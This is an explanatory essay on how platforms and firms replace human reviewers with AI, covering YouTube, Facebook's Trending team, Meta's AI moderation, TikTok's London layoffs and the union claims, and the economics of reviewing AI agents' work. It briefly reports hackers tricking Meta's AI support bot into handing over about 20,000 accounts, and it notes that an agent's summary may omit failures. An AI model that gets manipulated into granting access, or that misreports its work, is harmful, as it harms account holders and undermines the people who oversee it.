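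A YouTube reviewer can remove a video, restrict it to adults or leave it alone. If the creator appeals, a senior reviewer who did not make the first decision looks at the case, according to Google's *Transparency Report*. Facebook's parent company, renamed Meta in 2021, created the Oversight Board to review its moderation decisions. The board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* argues that people who appeal should be able to explain the context, for example that a post was satire.

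YouTube explained in *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) that its software normally finds a suspicious video and a reviewer then assesses it. Every quarter, reviewers cleared millions of videos that the software had flagged, and their decisions helped to train it. Figures on automated flagging are therefore easy to misread as figures on removal without human review. Of the 5.9 million videos that YouTube removed in the last quarter of 2019, software had flagged nearly 5.3 million. Android Central's *YouTube removed nearly 6 million videos for violations in a three-month period* took this to mean that no human was involved.

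People also write the rules and choose the thresholds. A manager who moves a threshold slightly can change the outcome for more posts in a day than a reviewer sees in a career.

### The Trending editors

Facebook launched its Trending feature in 2014 to list the news users were discussing. An algorithm found popular topics, and a small team of editors removed fake stories and wrote the descriptions. On 9 May 2016 the technology site Gizmodo quoted an unnamed former Facebook worker who said that the team "routinely suppressed" news of interest to conservatives, as Reuters' *Facebook 'Trending' Topics Bias Report Sparks Social Media Fury* (2016) recounts.

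John Thune, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, demanded an explanation from Facebook. He was also concerned that the company might have misled users by describing the Trending Topics list as the work of an objective algorithm, according to the committee's *Thune Statement on Facebook Response to Questions About "Trending Topics" Bias Allegations*. If he was right, Facebook had been attributing some of its editors' choices to an algorithm while the editors still worked there.

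Facebook had a commercial reason to look neutral. Its general counsel wrote in *Response to Chairman John Thune's letter on Trending Topics* (Stretch, 2016) that suppressing political content would go against the company's business objectives as well as its mission. An internal investigation found no evidence of systematic bias. At first Facebook kept the editors and promised clearer guidelines, more training and stronger review procedures, according to Reuters' *Facebook Says No Evidence of Political Bias In 'Trending Topics'* (2016).

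Three months later, on 26 August, Facebook laid off all 26 of them, 19 curators and seven copyeditors. Software now took an excerpt directly from a news article instead of using an editor's description. The company said in *Search FYI* that people would still check that each topic was tied to a current news event, to exclude topics such as #lunch, which users discuss every day.

By Sunday evening, two days after the layoffs, Trending was promoting a false report that Fox News had fired its presenter Megyn Kelly for supporting Hillary Clinton. The story received 200,000 likes, according to an *Atlantic* article quoted in Pixel Envy's *Facebook Trending Stories Are Now Guided Programmatically, Obviously*. Facebook apologized, saying the story had met the criteria for trending but should have been flagged as fake. A false story can easily look like a current news event when thousands of people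 are sharing it.

The *Washington Post* then recorded the trending stories every hour between 31 August and 22 September, and found five that were "indisputably fake" and three that were "profoundly inaccurate" (Ingram, 2016, *Facebook Still Has a Fake News Problem*). One former member of the Trending team called the result "beyond predictable". The *Post* had no comparable count from the months when the editors were there, so its figures don't show how many false stories the editors had been stopping. But Gizmodo reported that Facebook previously had a system to keep fake news from trending.

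Facebook said it automated Trending so that it could offer the feature in more countries, which would have been hard if people had to summarize every topic by hand. That efficiency motive explains why Facebook would have automated the feature eventually, but not why it dismissed the whole team in August 2016, before the software could recognize a hoax.

Facebook wrote that it was making the changes sooner because of feedback it had received earlier in the year, and that they would let its team "make fewer individual decisions about topics". Companies rarely admit publicly that they want employees to decide less. Robinson Meyer of the *Atlantic* thought Facebook was trying to "wriggle out of editorial responsibility", and the evidence fits his view. Facebook had found no systematic bias to correct, and the algorithm had its own bias towards whatever people were sharing most. The main gain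 was therefore that nobody could accuse a particular editor of favouring the Democrats.

### YouTube without its reviewers

In March 2020 YouTube, which had previously said it employed about 10,000 reviewers, closed its moderation offices because of the pandemic. With far fewer reviewers at work, it let software remove more videos and accepted that some removals would be mistakes. The alternative was to limit removals to what reviewers had time to check, which would have left more harmful videos up.

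YouTube deliberately accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety. Removals in those areas more than tripled, and some of the removed videos were harmless dares and challenges. Comment removals across the site also tripled, from 694 million to 2.1 billion, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* (2020).

| Quarter | Videos removed | Appeals | Videos reinstated | Share of appeals that succeeded |
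|---|---|---|---|---|
| October to December 2019 | 5.9 million | 109,000 | 23,000 | 22% |
| January to March 2020 | 6.1 million | 166,000 | 41,000 | 25% |
| April to June 2020 | 11.4 million | 325,000 | 161,000 | 50% |

Creators appealed about the same proportion of removals in the first and second quarters of 2020, but their appeals were twice as likely to succeed in the second. Software that finds videos for people to check evidently made many more mistakes when it removed them without human review. These figures don't measure the software's best possible accuracy, though, because YouTube had chosen to remove more doubtful videos than usual.

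As with insurance claims, appeals missed many errors, since creators appealed fewer than 3 percent of removals. A removal can normally bring a strike, a penalty against the creator's channel. YouTube suspended strikes for most videos removed without human review, which was fair to creators but gave them less reason to contest a mistake.

Facebook also sent many of its reviewers home, but its removals fell. On Facebook and its subsidiary Instagram, removals of child sexual abuse material dropped by almost half and removals of suicide-related content by 79 percent. Tubefilter interprets this as a decision to err on the side of removing less. Faced with the same shortage of reviewers, YouTube removed more harmless material while Facebook left up more harmful material. Software alone can't account for this difference, because managers decided how far to rely on it.

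That September, Neal Mohan, YouTube's chief product officer, told the *Financial Times* that the company was bringing back more reviewers. He said that machines "couldn't be as precise as humans" and that people made more nuanced decisions about hate speech, harassment and medical misinformation (quoted in Tubefilter, 2020).

If companies keep people in a decision loop only when it is efficient, they should bring them back when errors rise, as YouTube did. It paid for reviewers again even though its software could remove twice as many videos without them. The test is imperfect because YouTube had always described the arrangement as temporary and hadn't removed the reviewers to save money. YouTube also depends on creators, so wrongly removing their videos hurts the company too. A health insurer loses much less when it wrongly refuses to pay for a few days in a nursing home.

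In a later quarter, according to Google, YouTube removed 9.5 million videos and creators appealed 482,000 of those decisions. That is about 5 percent of removals, compared with fewer than 3 percent in 2020. YouTube restored only 15 percent of the appealed videos. The lower success rate could reflect better first decisions or more creators appealing without a good case.

### Meta's retreat from automation and its risk reviews

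In January 2025, two weeks before Donald Trump returned to the presidency, Meta announced that it would moderate less. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said that using automated systems to scan for every kind of violation had led to "too many mistakes and too much content being censored". Meta focused its automated searches on illegal material and the most serious violations.

By the third quarter, weekly enforcement mistakes had fallen by more than 90 percent, according to Particle. Part of that drop came from enforcing less, and users' measured exposure to nudity and sexual activity rose. Meta also reported that it had removed less than 0.1 percent of all content in error, while around one in ten of its removals was wrong. Both figures can be true because most posts never come close to breaking a rule.

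In the same year, Meta also began to automate the assessments it makes before launching a new feature, which check for risks such as exposing private information or harming young users. *Meta wants to replace its human workers with AI* (Burleigh, 2025) described internal documents on replacing the staff who reviewed these risks. According to Particle's *Meta to automate 90% of risk assessments*, Meta planned to automate up to 90 percent of the assessments, including some on misinformation and youth safety. AI would evaluate proposed features instantly, while human experts would still handle new or complex cases.

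Meta wanted to launch features faster, which is an efficiency gain if the AI catches the same problems the staff did. But part of a risk reviewer's job is to slow down colleagues who want to launch something, and a company may find this inconvenient even when the reviewer is right. If a harmful feature gets through, much of the harm falls on users, and Meta's accounts still show the saving.

Meta planned to keep more human review in Europe, where the Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess their risks. Its features are presumably much the same there, so the difference suggests that the law, rather than the difficulty of the work, determined how much human review Meta kept.

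### What Meta promised in 2026

A year after Kaplan's complaint, Meta decided that newer software could moderate better than people. The older programs had trouble with satire and changes in everyday language, but Meta expected LLMs to understand context better.

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would introduce more advanced AI "over the next few years" and rely less on outside vendors, which employ many of its reviewers. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of these vendors. Meta promised to switch only where the AI consistently did better than its existing methods. People would still write the rules, train and test the systems, and make the most serious decisions, such as reporting someone to the police.

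In Meta's early tests, the AI caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams did, with over 60 percent fewer mistakes. It also found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had caught. In one case it stopped a hacker by connecting three steps that would each have looked harmless to a reviewer: a login from a new place, a password change and edits to the profile.

In June the *Financial Times* reported that the change was happening much faster. LLMs had already taken over about half of the requests that would have gone to human reviewers, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). By the end of the year, AI was to handle nine out of ten moderation tasks for certain types of content.

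Other outlets exaggerated the plan. Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026) omits the restriction to certain types of content, and its headline presents the target as a cut in staff. If one type of content accounts for a fifth of all review requests, a 90 percent cut in that type reduces the total by only 18 percent. The target also came from insiders, and Meta did not publicly promise to meet it. A Chinese summary, 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), attributes the plans to four people with knowledge of them and says only that human review of some content "may" fall by more than 90 percent.

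Older software already handled most posts without a reviewer, so half of all review requests was less than half of Meta's moderation. But those requests were the doubtful cases, which the company had previously thought needed a person.

### Who hears the appeal

Meta promised in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that people would make the final decision when a user appeals the loss of an account. But in July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that Facebook and Instagram users who had wrongly lost their accounts could often appeal only through more AI. Both statements could be accurate if a person decides the last stage of an appeal but many users never reach it.

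An appeal is most useful when the second review doesn't repeat the errors of the first. Suppose a program wrongly bans 1,000 people and all of them appeal. If human reviewers get one in ten of these cases wrong, 100 people stay banned. If the same program reviews the same evidence again, it may uphold nearly all 1,000 bans, even if it is more accurate than the reviewers on ordinary posts. European law requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on these appeals, so platforms there can't leave them entirely to software.

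Hutchinson mentions that hackers had recently tricked Meta's AI support bot into giving them access to about 20,000 Instagram accounts.

In November, Meta employees told the *Guardian* that mass layoffs had left moderation with "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff (quoted in Heer, 2026, *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*). They also said that the AI missed nuance, especially in languages other than English, and took down posts it should have left alone. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) reports that one employee tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed. Even users who knew someone at Meta struggled to reach a person who could help.

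These employees had seen colleagues lose their jobs, which gave them a reason to be critical. But they were also in a good position to notice when nobody was left to correct a mistake, a problem that a test of the AI's accuracy wouldn't reveal.

### Thirteen percent fewer mistakes

Meta replied that in its latest tests the new systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans on average when enforcing against violating content, and found 10 percent more actual violations. A company can reduce wrongful removals by raising its threshold for removal, but then it misses more violations. Doing better on both means the AI is better than the reviewers at telling harmful posts from harmless ones, at least on average.

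A lower average error rate can hide a higher one for some groups. Suppose human reviewers misjudge 10 percent of posts in every language, while the AI misjudges 8 percent of English posts and 15 percent of posts in other languages. If nine-tenths of posts are in English, the AI's overall error rate is 8.7 percent, which is 13 percent lower than the reviewers', but people who post in other languages face 50 percent more mistakes than before. Meta's figures and its employees' complaints could therefore both be right. Meta's systems work in languages spoken by 98 percent of people online, compared with about 80 languages before, but they may not work equally well in all of them.

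An AI can also have a lower error rate than human reviewers and still make more mistakes, because it checks more posts. If reviewers judge a million posts and get 10 percent wrong, they make 100,000 mistakes. An AI that judges 1.5 million posts and gets 8.7 percent wrong makes 130,500. The extra checking may well be worthwhile, but more people will have a reason to complain.

A simple error count gives the same weight to deleting a joke about the weather as to closing the account through which a baker takes all her orders. Comparing AI with humans also doesn't show how well reviewers would do with the AI's help. In bank lending, people contributed most where the recorded data were thin, and a post in a local dialect about a conflict that began yesterday is probably a similar case.

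Meta could answer many of these questions by publishing results for each language and type of violation, along with the number of wrongful bans that users managed to reverse. The Oversight Board's co-chairs made a similar request in March. *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues) welcomed the possible benefits but urged the company to share its test results publicly and show how the models perform across cultures and conflict zones.

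### Money, politics and trauma

The *Financial Times* reported that the change could save Meta billions of dollars a year while the company was spending heavily on AI. Meta denies that cost is the reason and points to quality. It could have both motives, since any company would want a system that makes fewer mistakes and costs less. But the speed of the change fits a cost motive better. If quality were the only concern, Meta would have less reason to dismiss reviewers before dealing with its employees' complaints about weak oversight. In the same year as these cuts, Meta also considered making many of its teams up to 60 percent smaller, according to The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%*, although it later dropped the most aggressive part of that plan.

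Eliminating worker rents is an unlikely motive for replacing outsourced reviewers, many of whom earn very little. It may be a motive for replacing better-paid staff in Europe. In *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa*, Israel (2026) reported that platforms were cutting hundreds of moderation jobs in Ireland and Spain while moving some of the work to countries with lower costs. Where lower-paid people take over the work, AI can't be the whole explanation for the layoffs, and the saving on wages isn't an efficiency gain.

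Political pressure hasn't consistently favoured either people or machines, because politicians mostly care about what a platform removes. In 2016 Facebook got rid of editors because people accused them of bias, and in 2025 Meta cut back its automated searches because it thought they censored too much.

Reviewers' trauma is a more lasting reason to use machines. Reviewers may spend whole shifts looking at murders, child abuse and suicides. MIT Technology Review notes that journalists in 2019 found severe mental health problems among moderators at Facebook and YouTube. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said the work had given them post-traumatic stress disorder and other illnesses. In Kenya, former moderators have sued Meta and Sama, the outsourcing company that employed them. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it, but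 in 2024 the Court of Appeal allowed the cases to go ahead.

Hiring reviewers through other companies had already shifted some of the responsibility for these claims away from Meta. Replacing the reviewers with its own software removes the people who might sue, but it also leaves Meta without a contractor to blame for a bad decision. The American settlement was small compared with savings of billions a year. Fear of similar lawsuits may have made AI more appealing, especially if courts in more countries accept such cases, but it probably wasn't the main reason for replacing reviewers.

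Sparing people this work is a real gain whatever Meta's motive, though most of that gain would never appear in the company's accounts, because moderators bear most of the harm. Meta lists repetitive reviews of graphic content among the tasks that suit AI best. The gain will be smaller if people still have to watch the same videos to train the software and check its decisions. The job could even get harder for the remaining reviewers if the software handles the spam and obvious cases and leaves them only the worst material.

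## TikTok's London moderators and the union vote

TikTok's moderators in London watch much the same violent and sexual material as Facebook's. On 22 August 2025, a week before they were due to vote on forming a union, TikTok told them that their jobs were at risk. The company said it was reorganizing its moderation worldwide and would rely more on AI. Two groups of former employees have since gone to an employment tribunal, the British court for workplace disputes, arguing that TikTok wanted to stop them from unionizing.

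### From a hiring promise to a tribunal claim

Much of the workers' account comes from *TikTok faces first legal action over unlawful union-busting in London*, a press release by Foxglove, a non-profit that supports them. Foxglove describes internal TikTok documents from May 2025 that set out a plan to continue human moderation in London until at least the end of the year, because some kinds of content needed human judgment.

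In June TikTok announced it would add more than 500 jobs in Britain, bringing its workforce there to 3,000. Foxglove's head of legal later called this a promise to hire hundreds more moderators, but the passage Foxglove quotes is about the whole British workforce. TikTok could have added those jobs while closing its London moderation team.

Staff were due to vote on 29 August on whether they wanted recognition for United Tech and Allied Workers (UTAW), a branch of the Communication Workers Union. After the layoff notices and a 45-day consultation, TikTok asked them to sign termination agreements by 31 October, with worse terms for anyone who signed later. Sky News reported in November that more than 400 had agreed to leave and only five were still in consultation. Such agreements usually bar people from suing, which may be why so few of the 400 have brought claims.

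In December two moderators sent TikTok a legal letter, and by 19 January 2026 the dispute had reached an employment tribunal, according to TechRepublic's *TikTok Faces Legal Action in UK as Dismissed Staff Allege ‘Union Busting’* (2026). The moderators want their jobs back and compensation for lost pay. Four quality analysts then lodged a second claim, Cloete reported on 2 February in *TikTok facing second union busting lawsuit in the UK* (2026). TikTok calls the allegations baseless.

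Neither claim appears to have reached a judgment by mid-November 2026, when *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) described the workers as still fighting. Tribunals are slow at the moment, with a backlog that reached 64,000 cases that summer (*Britain's Employment Tribunal Backlog Hits 64,000 Cases as AI Drafted Claims Rise*, IBTimes UK, 2026).

### What the moderators wanted to change

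The moderators first decided to organize after TikTok changed their working hours and sick pay, which made life harder for those with children. They also objected to the pace. Foxglove says they had as little as six seconds to judge a video, while software tracked their on-screen activity and penalized them for stopping. In Wootton-Cane's *Why UK TikTok employees are considering legal action as whistleblowers speak out*, one moderator says TikTok at one point expected her to watch 1,200 videos a day. Others reported headaches and vertigo.

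A moderator who reviews 1,200 videos in an eight-hour day has 24 seconds for each. If a union had won 36 seconds, TikTok would have needed 50% more moderators to review the same number. That would have cost real money, but part of the existing saving came from wearing moderators out and harming their health. TikTok therefore had an obvious reason to prefer a workforce that couldn't bargain over the pace, although having a motive to resist the union doesn't prove that it acted on it.

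### What TikTok told Parliament

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had already questioned TikTok about misinformation, and in October unions and online safety campaigners urged it to investigate the layoffs. Ali Law, TikTok's public policy director for northern Europe, responded to their claims in a letter to the committee on 20 October, writing that the plans were "solely designed to improve the speed and efficacy of our moderation". Quinn reports in *Campaigners Demand TikTok “Comes Clean” Over AI Job Cuts* that, according to Law, roughly a third of the 400 London jobs at risk were in a team that did work such as labelling data for AI. The Independent reported that Law also wrote that most of the people affected were not front-line moderators. If so, the common description of 400 moderators losing their jobs to AI is an exaggeration.

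The committee then asked whether TikTok had assessed the risks. In a second letter, on 7 November, Law wrote that the company's analysis showed that using AI had a "positive impact on user safety". He shared neither the data nor a risk assessment, according to Nation.Cymru's *TikTok fails to ease MPs’ concerns over AI moderation* (2025). The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, said TikTok had "come up empty". TikTok answered that it publishes moderation statistics every quarter.

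Law had given a general reason for secrecy that April, writing in TikTok's *Follow-ups from 25 February oral evidence session* (2025) that some details of the company's safety systems could help people evade them. That is a good reason not to publish the words that trigger a review, but a much weaker reason to withhold the error rates of people and software in a test.

The November letter also described the cuts as "proposals only", a week after the deadline for signing termination agreements. Staff told Sky News they had already handed in their laptops. When MPs raised this at a hearing in March 2026, Law said the process was not complete because some people had signed settlements but others were still in consultation. That may be correct in employment law, but with more than 400 people leaving and five undecided, it gave MPs a misleading picture.

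Law told the same hearing that TikTok had completed the cuts at the end of 2025. The transcript, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Follow-up on Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms inquiry* (2026), also records his claim that TikTok tests such changes for speed and efficacy before making them, and that it had given some of the results to Ofcom, the regulator that enforces Britain's Online Safety Act. He said that better technology had overtaken some of the labelling work and that human moderators now saw 76 percent less graphic content. That is a benefit to the moderators, but Law didn't say how far human review had fallen overall. If people now check far fewer videos of every kind, they will also see fewer graphic ones.

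He argued for AI on the grounds that people face a trade-off between speed and accuracy, because moderators who take longer make better decisions but leave harmful videos up in the meantime. But TikTok set the pace at which its moderators worked, so its targets may have caused some of their mistakes. Software also has a trade-off, between missing harmful videos and removing harmless ones.

### What the automation figures leave out

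TikTok often cites the share of removals that software makes, which was over 85 percent in the autumn of 2025. According to Elton, it was over 97 percent by the second quarter of 2026, when TikTok removed more than 188 million videos. Better software or fewer human moderators could have produced this rise.

Suppose users upload 1,000 harmful videos. Software removes 900 of them, and reviewers find and remove 60 of the remaining 100. Software made 900 of the 960 removals, or about 94 percent. If the company dismisses all its reviewers and changes nothing else, the automated share of removals rises to 100 percent, while the number of harmful videos left up rises from 40 to 100.

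The remaining 3 percent of 188 million videos is still about 5.6 million in three months, or some 60,000 a day. As on Facebook and YouTube, software handles the clear cases and passes doubtful ones to people, so the remainder probably includes many of the hardest decisions.

The figure also leaves out harmless videos that reviewers rescue. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, complained that TikTok had penalized an educational post about misinformation, apparently because of its keywords or theme. The charity argues in *Why is TikTok penalising content designed to highlight misinformation?* that TikTok's removal figures depend on how the company defines a violation. When software wrongly removes a video and nobody corrects the mistake, it counts as another automated removal. One moderator told Wootton-Cane that TikTok's AI could mistake fingers in the shape of a gun for a real one,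 and stains on a wall for blood.

At the hearing, Law also cited the share of removed videos that TikTok found before any user reported them, which rose from 98.2 percent in the third quarter of 2024 to 99.3 percent a year later. The share removed before anyone had watched them rose from 85.5 to about 90 percent. These improvements don't show that TikTok could do without its London staff, because the quarter ended a month before the deadline for signing the agreements. The figures also cover only violations that TikTok found.

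There is little evidence from after the cuts. According to People vs Big Tech's *TikTok parental controls fail to protect children* (2026), campaigners set up test accounts for 13-year-olds in June 2026 and saw posts that glorified suicide and anorexia, even with TikTok's restricted mode turned on. Without the same test from a year earlier, it is unclear whether the layoffs made any difference.

On the day of the March hearing, police reported that sex offenders were using TikTok's virtual gifts to reward children for performing on livestreams. Daniel Zeichner, an MP on the committee, said a human being would have spotted this instantly. He may be right, but only if the livestream had reached a moderator, and no one at the hearing established whether the abuse took place before or after the cuts.

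### Moderators in Lisbon and Morocco

TikTok did not claim that AI alone would take over. In his November letter, Law credited the expected improvement to "AI, third parties and specialist teams", and third parties include outside companies that employ people. Sky News saw advertisements for moderators in Lisbon, and Wootton-Cane saw screenshots from TikTok's internal platform advertising others in Morocco. Sky News reported in *TikTok accused of 'backtracking' on safety commitments* (Carroll, 2025) that agency workers abroad would replace some of the London staff. TikTok said only that it had safety jobs in a variety of locations.

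John Chadfield, a national officer of the Communication Workers Union, called AI "a fantastic fig leaf" for greed. He thinks TikTok wants to employ specialists directly and outsource everyone else. He represents the people who lost their jobs, but TikTok's use of outside companies fits his description.

In a hypothetical example, a London team reviews 100,000 doubtful videos a week. After the team closes, AI reviews 60,000 of them and a contractor's staff in another country review the other 40,000. TikTok can truthfully say that AI has reduced human review, although those 40,000 reviews have only moved abroad. If the contractor's staff spend as long on each video as the Londoners did, the lower wage bill for that work is not an efficiency gain. TikTok has published nothing that shows the actual split.

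Moving the work also affects who can organize. A ballot in London gives no rights to a contractor's employees in Morocco, who would have to start again with a different employer under different laws. *TikTok workers sue employer over 'union-busting' firings* (2025), an article by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, reports that moderators in Turkey who reviewed TikTok videos for the outsourcing company Telus Digital are suing it, saying it fired them after they tried to unionize. That case is against the contractor, so it isn't evidence of what TikTok's managers wanted in London. But outsourcing puts another company between the platform and the dispute, as it did for Meta.

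### Why London, and why that week

TikTok's best evidence that it wasn't just trying to stop the London vote is that it was cutting similar jobs in many places. On the day of the notices, it told AFP that it was continuing a reorganization begun the year before and concentrating its work in fewer locations (*TikTok's UK content moderation jobs at risk in AI shift*, 2025). In October 2024 it had already put at least 125 of about 500 British safety jobs at risk, along with about 500 jobs in Malaysia (TBIJ, *TikTok plans mass job cuts on UK moderation and safety teams*, 2024). It also cut moderation teams in Berlin and the Netherlands.

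However, the earlier British cuts don't entirely predate the union. A UTAW organizer said in early 2026 that TikTok's London workers had been unionizing for three years. A worldwide plan can explain why TikTok closed the London team without explaining why it announced the closure seven days before the ballot. If the union had won, TikTok would probably have had to deal with it during the layoffs. Managers who had already decided to close the team could have brought the announcement forward to avoid that.

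The May documents make a sudden change of plan more likely, but perhaps not as much as Foxglove suggests. They reportedly showed plans for London moderation to continue until at least the end of 2025. Staff who signed the agreements stopped working around the end of October and stayed on the payroll until 30 December, so the plan changed by as little as two months. The reported view that some of the work needed human judgment is more damaging, because TikTok would have to explain what its managers learned between May and August that changed their minds. It might be able to do that with its test results.

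The second claim contains the most specific evidence of a motive. The four analysts checked the work of TikTok's outsourced moderators overseas. According to Foxglove's *UK TikTok hit with second union-busting lawsuit in two months*, TikTok announced in September 2025 that it was replacing their team with "AI Data Operations Specialists" and told the team to apply for the new jobs. The work was almost identical apart from an "AI element", and the analysts already used TikTok's AI tools. Union members applied, but only non-members got jobs. The 11 people left in the old team, all union members, lost their jobs.

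If AI had made the analysts' work unnecessary, TikTok would have had no reason to recruit for nearly the same job. But the exclusion of union members could still be a coincidence if few people applied. If six people applied for four jobs and two of them were union members, a random draw would leave out both union members once in 15 times. With 20 applicants, 11 of them union members, and nine jobs, it would leave out all 11 about once in 168,000 times. Foxglove's press release doesn't give the number of applicants, and TikTok might show that it hired on past performance. Lynda Ouazar, one of the four, says that she was a top performer and that managers began to criticize her work only after she became active in the union.

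Two other tests of motive are of little help so far. TikTok could have kept its London staff and given them better software, but nobody has published a comparison of that option with the one it chose. There is also no sign that TikTok has brought reviewers back, as YouTube did in 2020. It might have no reason to do so, either because the new system works or because its mistakes mostly harm users rather than the company.

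On the public evidence, the worldwide reorganization is the more likely reason TikTok closed the London team, and the union ballot may well have affected the date. If Foxglove's account is complete, the selection of the analysts is harder to explain without hostility to the union.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

British law treats a dismissal as automatically unfair if the main reason for it was union activity, so the tribunal will need to know who chose London, when they chose it and what they knew about the ballot. A plan dated before the ballot was arranged that already included London and 22 August would largely clear TikTok of the first claim. A message proposing an earlier announcement because of the vote would strongly support that claim. The moderators are challenging both the notices and the dismissals, so they could win on the notices and lose on the dismissals. For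 the analysts, the most useful documents would be the full list of applicants, their scores and the reasons for each rejection.

The tribunal doesn't have to decide whether AI moderates better than people do. Answering that would require TikTok's test results comparing the error rates of the London staff, the software and the contractors on the same videos, along with contractor numbers before and after the cuts. Ofcom may get some of this data. In autumn 2026 a court rejected a challenge by TikTok, Meta and X to its demands for moderation data, according to Law360 UK's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands*. But Ofcom could receive the data without publishing it, and TikTok could settle privately with its former employees, in which case the documents about the ballot might never become public.

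## AI agents in office and software work

AI agents can take over jobs that last hours or days, unlike the few-second judgments TikTok moderators made about videos, because they work toward a goal through many steps and choose which files to open and which programs to run along the way. Companies use them to write software, prepare reports and answer customers. The efficiency argument for removing people is strongest here, since an agent may finish a job in minutes and then wait until the next morning for someone to approve it.

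### Where a person can approve the work

Suppose a shop's website charges some customers twice, and an engineer asks an agent to fix it. The agent searches the code for the part that handles payments, writes a plan, changes a few files and runs some tests. If a test fails, it reads the error message and tries again. When the tests pass, it submits the change with a summary of what it did.

The engineer is in the loop if she approves the plan, each risky step (such as deleting a file) or the finished change before it reaches customers. If the agent releases the change itself while she watches, she is only on the loop. If it does so overnight with nobody watching, she is out of the loop.

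Checking only the finished change is quick, but the reviewer may miss damage the agent did along the way or a failure its summary leaves out. Watching every step is barely possible because, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, agents produce plans, reasoning and actions faster than a person can meaningfully review them.

As agents get faster, human review takes up a larger share of the total time. Suppose an agent needs an hour to do a job and a person needs another hour to review it. If the next agent needs only six minutes, the total falls from 120 minutes to 66, and review accounts for 91 percent of it. Even an instant agent would save only six minutes more, so a manager who wants a bigger saving has to shorten the review or drop it.

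Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build an economic model of this problem. Computing power keeps lowering the cost of doing a task, but the cost of checking it depends on human time. The first AI products to spread widely produced chat, images and short pieces of code, which people could check in seconds. For longer tasks, the model predicts that firms will profit from using unverified work. Automated tests and other AI systems can do some of the checking, but Catalini and colleagues warn that an AI checker may miss the same errors as the AI it checks.

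Some companies already let agents do most of a job. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told staff in a memo quoted by Business Today (2026) that some tasks had gone from hours to minutes, and that "soon we won't need to be in the loop on some tasks at all". Gergely reports in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that the software companies Linear and Anthropic have experimented with agents that fix bugs automatically. The experiments went better than people would have expected until recently, but the code still needed review. At another company, with 70 engineers, one engineer runs each project.

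### What a review is worth

Whether a review pays for itself depends on four numbers: the chance that the agent's work contains a serious error (p), the share of those errors that the reviewer catches (d), the cost of an error that gets through (L) and the cost of the review (r). The review is worth doing when

p × d × L > r

In an invented example, an engineer reviews each change an AI agent makes, and each review takes half an hour and costs $50. Four percent of the changes contain a serious error, she catches 60 percent of these errors, and each one she misses costs $3,000. A review therefore prevents an average loss of $72, more than its cost.

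Now suppose a better agent makes serious errors in 1 percent of its changes. A review still costs $50 but prevents an average loss of only $18. If the company makes 1,000 changes a month, dropping the reviews frees 500 hours of engineers' time, worth $50,000. It also lets through six more errors, which cost $18,000. The company gains $32,000 a month, so its managers have a reason to drop the reviews even if they have no wish for control.

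Dropping the review is an efficiency gain only if the $3,000 covers everyone's losses. If each error also costs customers $7,000, a review prevents an average loss of $60. Dropping it then causes a net loss of $10 per change, although the company still saves $32.

Banerjee and Singh (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, apply similar reasoning to whole jobs. In their model, a firm should replace a person with AI when the AI costs less than the person, even after including the expected costs of unreliability, legal trouble and damage to the firm's reputation. They present this as a rule for minimizing an organization's costs, not as a description of how managers behave.

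A company can often do better by reviewing some changes than by reviewing all or none. Suppose eight of the month's ten errors are in 100 changes to the payment system. Reviewing only those changes costs $5,000 and prevents losses of $14,400. But it is hard to predict where the errors will be. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, studies AI that does one task very well and fails at another that looks almost the same. In his model, checking is most valuable when the AI is almost good enough to use unchecked.

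Gans, Susan Athey and Kevin Bryan argued in 2020 that a firm may sensibly leave a decision to a person even when an AI predicts better, because someone with the final say has more reason to find things out. Suppose an AI working from company records picks the right supplier 85 percent of the time, and a purchasing manager with the same records does so 75 percent of the time. If the choice is hers, she may visit the suppliers and raise her success rate to 90 percent, but she has little reason to go if the AI decides. A test that gives both the same records would not show this advantage.

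### Why workers delegate too much

Managers tend to judge an AI by its average score, but workers may run into its weak areas more often than managers would expect from that score. Gans compares the AI to a bridge with a safe span of 2 metres and a dangerous span of 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge walks 80 percent of the distance on the dangerous one. Similarly, a test that weights each area of work equally understates the errors if the weak areas contain more of the actual tasks. In the basic version of his model, the average error is twice as large in use as in the test.

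Workers may still delegate more than their firm would like, because doing a task themselves takes effort. In Gans's model, the firm wants a worker to delegate only when the AI's output is worth having despite its errors. The worker also counts the effort she saves, so she delegates more often. This can still leave the two of them better off overall. If delegation costs the firm $30 in errors but saves the worker effort she values at $40, their combined gain is $10.

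The waste is clearer when errors hurt the employer more than the worker. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who decides whether to delegate tasks to AI and how carefully to check the results. With the paper's illustrative values, a worker succeeds at 75 percent of tasks on her own. If the AI succeeds at only half of the tasks, a worker of middling speed who is bad at spotting its mistakes does the work herself. If the AI improves to 65 percent, she delegates everything and checks nothing, because the effort she saves is worth more to her than the extra failures. The better AI therefore lowers the success rate from 75 to 65 percent, and the employer loses more than she gains.

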